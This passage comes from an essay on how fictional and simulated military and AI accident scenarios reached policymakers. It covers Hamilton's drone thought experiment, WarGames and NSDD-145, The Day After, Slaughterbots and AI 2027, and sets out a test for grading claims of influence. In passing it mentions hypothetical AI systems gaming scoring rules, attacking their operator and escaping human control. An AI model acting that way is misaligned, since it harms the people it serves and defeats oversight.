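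One column can't prove that the label made the difference. The missile scenario had no officer saying "we were training it", and the drone story appeared during a wave of public alarm about AI. CSET's label is also easy to separate from the missile story, which names a real organisation, US Strategic Command. The label is on page 5 of the brief and the story begins on page 7, so a screenshot of the story alone would leave the label out. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) prints the word "Scenario" at the start of each invented case, so a screenshot of a whole case would include the label. In one case, a system told to reduce the sound of gunfire begins attacking construction sites and fireworks.

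### Rules for publication

The first sentence should name the type of product as exactly as possible. "Simulation" is especially risky, because many readers will assume that a computer ran the scenario. Hamilton could have begun, "Here is a thought experiment that nobody has run." The same description should appear on every slide, caption and boxed story that somebody might copy separately. Verbs should also show that the events are hypothetical, as in "the drone would attack the tower", because "it started destroying the tower" could be a line from a test log.

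The report should then state what the organisers ran, with whom and how many times. If they ran nothing, it should say so. A percentage should appear with the count behind it, so that Payne's 95 percent, for example, becomes 20 of 21 games between three language models. The writer also has to mark invented numbers where they appear, because a note in an appendix will not follow a figure into a newspaper. A report on a Global Eye wargame, with results made up for this example, might begin:

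> This report describes a wargame about an invented missile-defence system. Twelve crews of former officers each played the same scenario once, and five of them approved a false launch. The organisers decided when the false alarm would occur, so the game does not measure how often false alarms would happen in reality.

The writer should list real precedents separately and state which part of the story each one supports. For the drone story, the list could include the boat and the robot as examples of systems exploiting a scoring rule or a human check. The entry for "attacks its operator" should read "no precedent cited". If a story is labelled only "based on real events", readers can't tell which events were real and may assume that the worst one was.

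Before publication, the organisers should write the correction they would need if a newspaper reported the story as fact. They should also choose someone who can answer journalists that day, since The Guardian asked both the society and the Air Force for comment before the story spread further. The society's correction could have read:

> Correction, 2 June 2023: This article said that the US Air Force had trained a drone in a simulation in which it killed its operator. No such simulation took place. Colonel Hamilton was describing a thought experiment.

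This version repeats the false claim so that readers know what was wrong, then corrects it in the next sentence. It should go directly above the passage it corrects. The headline and every later mention of a "test" should also change. The organisers can then send the correction to the outlets that repeated the claim and post it in full wherever they promoted the original.

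## Fictional accidents and wars that reached policymakers

Colonel Hamilton's drone story spread as news by mistake, but some writers and film-makers have deliberately put fictional accidents and wars in front of people in power. Presidents have watched or read several of these works, and diplomats and officers have seen others. Admirers often credit the works with changing policy, but their usual evidence is that a decision came soon after somebody saw the work, which doesn't show that the work caused the decision.

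### A test of influence

To test such a claim, an analyst can ask who saw the work and when, what decision followed, which document or witness links the two, and what else could explain the decision. The analyst can then assign one of three grades. Influence is *documented* if a record from the time, or a witness with direct knowledge, shows that the work affected the decision. It is *plausible* if the decision-maker knew the work beforehand and the decision fits it, but no document or witness links them or other causes would have been enough. It is *only asserted* if the evidence shows only who saw the work, or if somebody claims an effect without supporting it.

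Each grade applies to one effect, because a film can prompt a president to ask a question without affecting the policy his officials write a year later.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles that President Reagan announced in March 1983, shows how the test works. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces the plan to a council of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals, led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Reagan reportedly took language for his speech from the council's reports. Shared wording is good evidence that he used the council's advice, because two writers seldom arrive at the same phrases by chance, but it doesn't show that the writers' fiction influenced him. He also had other advisers, including the physicist Edward Teller, who had long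 argued for missile defence.

New America also mentions two theories that Reagan got the idea from fiction. In one, the source was a death ray in a 1940 film he starred in. In the other, it was the glass domes that protect Martian cities in novels he read as a boy. Nobody has offered a document or a witness to support either theory.

### "WarGames" and the computer security directive

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into an American military computer, believing it belongs to a games company. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly launches a real nuclear war. This is a military AI accident by the definition used here.

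The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had done serious research. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, told them that intruders could get into supposedly isolated military computers because staff left connections open so they could work from home at weekends. The general in charge at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, told them he slept well because he, not a machine, made the decisions.

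MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines interviews with passages from *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Lasker, whose parents had been friends of the Reagans, arranged a screening at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after the film's release. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended, recalls that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. Four days later the president described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same question. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

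The film is documented to have prompted a question from the president, which the country's most senior military officer answered. Kaplan goes further, writing that the question set off memos, working groups and studies that led, 15 months later, to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive set up a senior committee on the security of government computers and communications. It also gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, a leading role in the work.

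Declassified papers support some of this. A draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a covering note of 7 September 1983 to the CIA's leadership. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24, a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The note's author thought that adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope, a change that a president worried by *WarGames* would have wanted.

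But the film and the president's question do not appear in the note, the draft, or the published text of the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). That text justifies the policy by citing the rapid spread of microelectronics, the merging of computers with telecommunications, and foreign states' extensive use of interception.

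The policy also had its own history. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes an order the Ford administration issued in response to Soviet interception. According to GAO testimony, a House subcommittee also stressed the need to revise federal guidance on information security in an April 1984 report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 1976 | The Ford administration directs the NSA to help protect private communications |
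| 1977 | The Carter administration issues PD-24 on protecting telecommunications |
| 23 September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a computer crime bill |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks Vessey whether it could happen |
| About 15 June 1983 | Vessey answers |
| 29 August 1983 | Officials meet to rewrite PD-24 and add computers |
| April 1984 | A House subcommittee publishes its report on computer security |
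| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

The film's influence on the directive is therefore plausible. The film may explain why officials reopened PD-24 that summer and extended it to computers, but it did not create the policy, parts of which were seven or eight years old. A note from Vessey's staff to de Graffenreid that mentioned the president's question would raise the grade from plausible to documented.

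NSDD-145 also addressed only half of the film's warning. It dealt with keeping intruders out, but not with a computer that cannot tell a game from a war. Congressman Jack Brooks objected to giving the NSA a role in Americans' daily lives, and Congress passed a law that removed much of the authority the directive had given the agency.

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, has made a larger claim. He told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took their systems offline and put more people in the loop. He cites no document to support this, and the general at NORAD had told the screenwriters years earlier that a person was already in charge.

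New America also credits *WarGames* with an anti-hacking law that later developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Members of Congress watched clips of the film during their hearings, but its effect on the result is harder to establish. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a computer crime bill held in September 1982, more than eight months before the film came out. Congress then had a real case to consider, the Milwaukee 414s, young hackers who had broken into computers across the country. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Attacks on computers* summarises the hearings on their activities and counts six House bills on computer crime introduced in the same session. The film probably made the subject easier to explain to legislators who had never used a modem. It is plausible that it also won votes, but that is a guess.

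### "The Day After" and Reagan's nuclear policy

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

The film's effect on Reagan's policy is less clear. Montgomery and Nelson suggest that a briefing on the American nuclear war plan made him sensitive to the danger, and that the film then increased his concern. The order may have been the reverse, since he recorded a "most sobering" briefing on the plan in his diary on 18 November, more than a month after he watched the film. In the same entry he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and planned to argue that "it shows why we must keep on doing what we are doing", so both opponents of the arms race and the president building the weapons could use the film.

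The film plausibly influenced Reagan's nuclear policy, as one of several causes. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Other explanations include the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September 1983 and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow that November. Montgomery and Nelson add that Reagan's reading of the Bible had led him to expect Armageddon in the form of a nuclear war. The treaty also required a Soviet leader who was willing to sign.

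Weinberg, the aide at the *WarGames* screening, rejects even that. In The Washington Times (2018), he calls it the only film he knew to affect Reagan's thinking in office, but says it reinforced a fear of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union well before any of the Camp David films came out. Weinberg's account is valuable because he was present, but he worked for Reagan and wrote a book about the film nights, so he had reason both to take the films seriously and to deny that they determined policy.

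In the same Washington Times column, Weinberg wonders whether Reagan was thinking of *WarGames* when he walked out of his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The film isn't needed to explain the walkout, since by Weinberg's own account Gorbachev had demanded that the United States give up SDI and Reagan refused. Montgomery and Nelson report that Reagan had prepared for the summit by reading *Red Storm Rising*, Tom Clancy's novel about a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union. That answers only the first question of the test.

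### "The Cobra Event" and a story that was wrong

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) imagines a terrorist attack on New York with an engineered virus. According to Montgomery and Nelson, President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading it, although its premise was biologically implausible.

The book plausibly influenced Clinton, but he had other reasons to act. In 1995, a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme. To isolate the book's effect, an analyst would have to compare the budget requests officials drafted before Clinton read it with those they drafted afterwards.

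Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) is the opposite case. In the novel, an airliner crashes into the Capitol, which is why broadcasters interviewed Clancy as a terrorism expert on 11 September 2001. The plot came close to the real attack, but the novel became famous among security experts only afterwards, when it was too late to use. The other book got its science wrong but may have influenced a president, so neither a story's accuracy nor its influence is good evidence of the other.

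Officials who act on an implausible story may also plan around its inaccurate details, for example by preparing only for an engineered bioweapon when a natural outbreak is more likely.

### "Ghost Fleet" and its military readers

In 2015, P.W. Singer and August Cole published *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war in which China attacks the United States. Unlike the makers of *WarGames*, they wrote mainly for people who plan wars. According to Montgomery and Nelson, Singer wanted to help the United States win wars fought with future weapons. In the story, sabotaged Chinese-made microchips disable American aircraft, and the Navy has to bring old ships out of storage. The endnotes refer to real technology.

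According to New America, military academies were teaching the book by 2018. A place on a reading list is evidence that officers read a book, but not that it changed what they did. Concern about foreign microchips in American weapons also existed well before 2015, so linking a later rule on suppliers to the book would require separate evidence.

The Pentagon later called a test programme for uncrewed ships "Ghost Fleet Overlord", possibly after the novel. Sailors had long used "ghost fleet" for ships laid up in reserve, so the programme's staff could also have chosen the name independently. Even if they took it from the book, they might have named an existing project after a story they enjoyed. The use of *Ghost Fleet* in teaching is documented, but on this evidence its effect on what the armed forces bought has only been asserted.

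### "Slaughterbots" at the United Nations talks

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. A company director shows an audience a palm-sized drone that finds a person by face recognition and kills with an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students, so the film depicts deliberate killing rather than an accident. The AI researcher Stuart Russell appears at the end and asks for a ban.

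Campaigners screened it in Geneva the same month, as governments were beginning formal expert talks on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. The audience was well chosen, because the people at the talks were the ones who could negotiate a treaty.

The film did not prompt the talks, since governments had discussed the subject informally in Geneva since 2014 and had decided in December 2016 to set up the expert group. In 2019 they agreed on a set of guiding principles, which did not include the ban that Russell had asked for. A diplomat's account of changing position after the screening, or a national statement that used an argument from the film, would support a claim of influence. Without such evidence, the claim that the film affected the negotiations is only an assertion, although its audience is documented.

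For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and observed its main events, a method better suited to finding such links. Montgomery and Nelson, who draw on her work, note that both sides of the debate use science fiction. Some people bring up *The Matrix* as a warning, and others dismiss a danger because it sounds like science fiction. A frightening film may therefore help opponents of a ban portray the whole subject as fantasy.

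### Young and Carpenter's survey experiment

If fiction does not influence diplomats directly, it might influence voters, who then put pressure on governments. In a 2018 paper, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether fiction influences voters. They described the results on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers.

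Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Participants said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots, and gave their opinions on autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave an opinion, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

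Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. The article gives the direction of this effect but not its size. When participants explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

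The link between watching science fiction and wariness is a correlation, so the films may have made viewers wary, or wary people may enjoy such films. The study deliberately varied the order of the questions, so the stronger opposition among fans who were reminded of science fiction is better evidence of cause. But that effect appeared in only one part of the sample and not in the whole, so it could be due to chance and needs to be replicated.

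"No significant effect" also does not rule out a small effect. A survey with two groups of 500, about half of each opposed to the weapons, has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 9 percentage points. It would usually miss a shift of 3 points, which could matter in a close vote. The experiment also reminded people of films they had already seen rather than showing them a new one, so it provides little evidence about the days after a broadcast like that of *The Day After*.

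Presenting autonomous weapons as necessary appears to work on more people. In *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Michael Horowitz reports that public support for the weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. If so, a scenario in which only a machine can react in time may raise support more than a robot with glowing red eyes lowers it.

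Young and Carpenter conclude from their experiment that popular culture may not have much effect on the public's attitudes to foreign policy. This doesn't contradict the *WarGames* case, in which a president watched the film on Saturday and questioned his top general on Wednesday, because a film can influence a president without changing public opinion.

### "AI 2027" and its readers in government

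The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the two governments are drawn into a race. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to regain control of their systems.

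JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about the subject. When the interviewer asked whether the government might need to pause AI development, Vance said he did not know and raised the possibility that China would not pause. A reader could find in the story a reason to pause or a reason to continue, because it contains both a dangerous race and a dangerous rival. Reagan had likewise seen in *The Day After* a reason to continue the policy it seemed to attack.

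It is documented that Vance read the story, but the claim that it affected any decision is only an assertion, since neither his remarks nor the timing connects it to a particular order, budget or law. In the same months, reports from AI companies, briefings by intelligence agencies and competition with China all gave the government reasons to act on AI.

*AI 2027* differs from the older works because its authors have compared its predictions with events. They judged that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the story, then revised this to "more like 75%" in a July 2026 note. At 65 percent, a development that the story places 12 months ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75 percent it would take 16. The difference matters to an official deciding whether a safeguard can wait for the next budget.

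The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, so a second grader would be useful. The grades also cover only the technical forecasts for one early part of the story. Those forecasts are doing fairly well, but their accuracy does not make the story's political events, such as spies stealing a model or a president ignoring a warning, more or less likely.

### Fiction that governments order

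Some governments now seek out fiction on their own initiative. New America reports that by 2018 the US Marines were using science fiction to think about future wars, the Army Cyber Institute was presenting threats in graphic novels, and a think tank made up entirely of science fiction writers was advising intelligence agencies.

France's armed forces ministry set up the Red Team Défense, a group of writers and artists who imagined threats the country could face between 2030 and 2060. One of their first stories is about a pirate nation formed by people displaced by rising seas. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned Singer and Cole to write eight short stories about new military technology, which it published in 2023. Singer and Cole call this "useful fiction", meaning stories that present research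 in a form busy officers will read to the end.

The first question of the test is easy to answer for commissioned fiction, because the government has paid for the work and chosen the readers. The second is harder, because a ministry that orders a story about a subject is usually already worried about it, so a later decision on that subject may have the same cause as the commission. The French case is harder still, because any scenario that changed a weapons programme is probably secret.

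Commissioning can also narrow what people imagine. Montgomery and Nelson point out that American agencies often ask futurists to explore specific scenarios and then come to see those scenarios as more likely. A ministry could reduce this problem by letting the writers choose some of the threats.

Published books and invited speakers do not show whether fiction improves planning, but the ministry could test this at little cost. It could randomly assign half of a planning staff to read a story about an AI accident and the other half to read a plain memo with the same facts. A month later, both groups would draft a plan for introducing a new AI system, and assessors who did not know which group was which would count the relevant safeguards. If the story helped, its readers would include more of them. The test would also show whether those readers protected the system only against the accident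 in the story.

### CSET's recommendations since 2021

CSET's brief on AI accidents ended with requests to the American government, so its influence can be tested in a different way from a film's. Arnold and Toner wanted the government to share information about accidents, fund safety research, develop standards and the means to test against them, and cooperate with other countries. Governments have since taken some action in all four areas.

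| What Arnold and Toner recommended in 2021 | What happened later | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A government repository of accidents and near misses | The OECD opened its incident monitor in 2023; a California law of 2025 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents | Publicity about chatbots after 2022; long experience of reporting in aviation and cybersecurity |
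| Federal money for research on robustness, specification and assurance | In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly with philanthropic money | Congress had already called for research on trustworthy AI; the donors had their own priorities |
| Standards, and a National AI Testbed with shared data, code and test environments | The standards agency NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and has released software for testing models | Congress had ordered the framework before the brief appeared |
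| Research alliances, international standards and possible engagement with China | In 2023 the United States, China and others signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks; in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | New and more capable models; decades of nuclear diplomacy |

The third row shows most clearly why the order of events is not enough to infer cause. The NIST framework came out after Arnold and Toner's brief, but Congress had already ordered it in the defence authorisation act for 2021, so the brief cannot have prompted that order. Arnold and Toner mention the order in their brief and propose the testbed as an addition.

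For the other rows, influence is plausible at most. Officials in Washington read CSET's work, and the brief's recommendations were specific enough to copy. But many researchers were asking for similar things, and a testbed or an incident database is an obvious idea to anyone who knows how aviation became safer. An analyst could check whether bills and agency plans cite the brief, or ask the people who drafted them. A shared distinctive detail, such as the same list of accident types, would be more convincing than a general resemblance.

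The recommendations have also made the most progress in civilian law, which matters least for military accidents. California's law covers companies that develop very large models, but does not govern how the Pentagon uses a targeting system. The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A military force could therefore have an accident like the one in the Global Eye story and publish nothing about it without breaking either law.

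### Policies that cite simulations

The third question of the test is much easier to answer when a policy names the scenario or game behind it. NSDD-145 does not name one, so historians have to work from a note to the CIA and the memories of people who were in the room.

After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of researchers for advice, and they published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. They argued that lawmakers should not have to wait for observed harm, and listed modelling and simulations among the evidence that can justify acting earlier. The incident-reporting law followed in September, and Newsom presented it as building on the group's recommendations. But the researchers endorsed simulation as a method, alongside historical comparisons and adversarial testing, so the law is not evidence that a single wargame changed policy.

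Another advantage of exercises with officials among the players is that at least some of the audience knows how such decisions are made. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" sessions, for example, included current or former government principals. If one of them later proposed a way to establish whether an AI attack was accidental, RAND's notes would show whether the idea had come up in the session, though the participant might already have had it. Organisers can check for this by asking players before the game to write down the three measures they would take first, and asking them a year later which measures they have proposed.
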